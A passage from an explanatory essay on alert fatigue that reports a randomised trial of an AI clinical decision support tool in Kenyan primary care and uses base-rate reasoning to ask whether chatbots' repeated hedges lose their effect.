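For treatment decisions, clinicians had good reason to take a red alert more seriously than a yellow one. But the reviewers found an error in a third of the visits that ended with a green tick, so a green tick did not reliably mean the treatment was right. For decisions about tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour.

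### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a later randomised trial that focused on patients' health. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms or an unplanned trip to hospital.

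Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimated failure rate was lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

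A panel of Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified.

False alarms can't explain most of this, because the advice was usually sound. AI Consult avoids the base-rate problem because the errors it looks for are common. The figures from the 2025 study imply that reviewers found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool, so even a fairly rough detector would often be right.

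Partial compliance seems to have been a bigger problem than complete rejection. Clinicians completely rejected the advice in 232 cases, so they followed some or all of it in at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions. For example, a clinician might have changed a prescription but skipped a recommended test. A study that counted only complete rejections would have missed most of the unjustified decisions.

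These figures don't show that the clinicians were tired of alerts, which would require evidence that the same clinicians had followed similar advice more closely before. The trial also added no incentives to follow the advice, while the 2025 study relied on coaching and comparisons between colleagues. Some clinicians may have thought a recommendation was too expensive for the patient, or received it after explaining their plan.

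Clinicians may also have learned from experience that ignoring a red alert is safe. Treatment failed for only about one patient in fifty, so a clinician who ignored good advice would rarely see harm within two weeks. When someone ignores a correct warning and sees nothing go wrong, the warning can feel like a false alarm. Our patient could reach the same conclusion if she took ibuprofen with warfarin once and felt fine.

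### Do repeated hedges wear out?

The base-rate calculation also applies to chatbots, because a hedge warns that an answer may be wrong. Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of its answers wrong, and hedges 80% of the wrong ones and 30% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it hedges 40 wrong ones and 285 right ones, so 12% of its hedged answers are wrong. If a new version gets only 1% of answers wrong but hedges the same shares of right and wrong ones, under 3% of its hedged answers are wrong. A developer who makes a model more accurate without adjusting how often it hedges will therefore make its hedges easier to ignore.

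A permanent notice that the chatbot can make mistakes is the extreme case. It appears with every answer, so the share of notices attached to a wrong answer is the chatbot's error rate.

Ignoring a hedge can do more harm than ignoring a conflict alert, because the controllers had often spotted the danger before the alert. If the patient has learned to skip the first line after twenty hedged answers about cough syrup and vitamins, she may also skip it when the hedge matters. But a hedge doesn't block the screen or require a click, so it may annoy her less than a pop-up annoys a doctor.

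The hedging experiments described earlier can't show whether this happens, because they were too short. Kim and colleagues asked each person eight questions, and Bo and colleagues asked four. Li and Steyvers asked for 50 judgements, but gave feedback after each one. The self-rated experts studied by Wolczynski and colleagues showed the closest sign of fatigue, but they seemed to tire of constant advice rather than hedges.

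A proper test would give groups of regular users the same answers for several weeks but vary how often the assistant hedged in each group. It would then attach the same hedge to the same wrong answers in every group and record how many people checked them. Companies that run chatbots are well placed to run this test because they control the wording and can see whether users open a source or ask a follow-up question. They would also need to know what users decided, because someone who closes the chat and calls a pharmacist looks the same in the records as someone who ignored the warning.

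Until developers have such results, they can borrow some of Penda's methods. They can record where a hedge would have appeared without showing it, which gives them a baseline of how people behave without a warning. They can also reserve the most intrusive warnings for cases where the user should do something different, and avoid repeating a warning the user has already dealt with. If our patient has confirmed that her pharmacist knows about the warfarin, the assistant needn't mention the drug in every answer about her back, but it should mention it again if she asks about a new painkiller.
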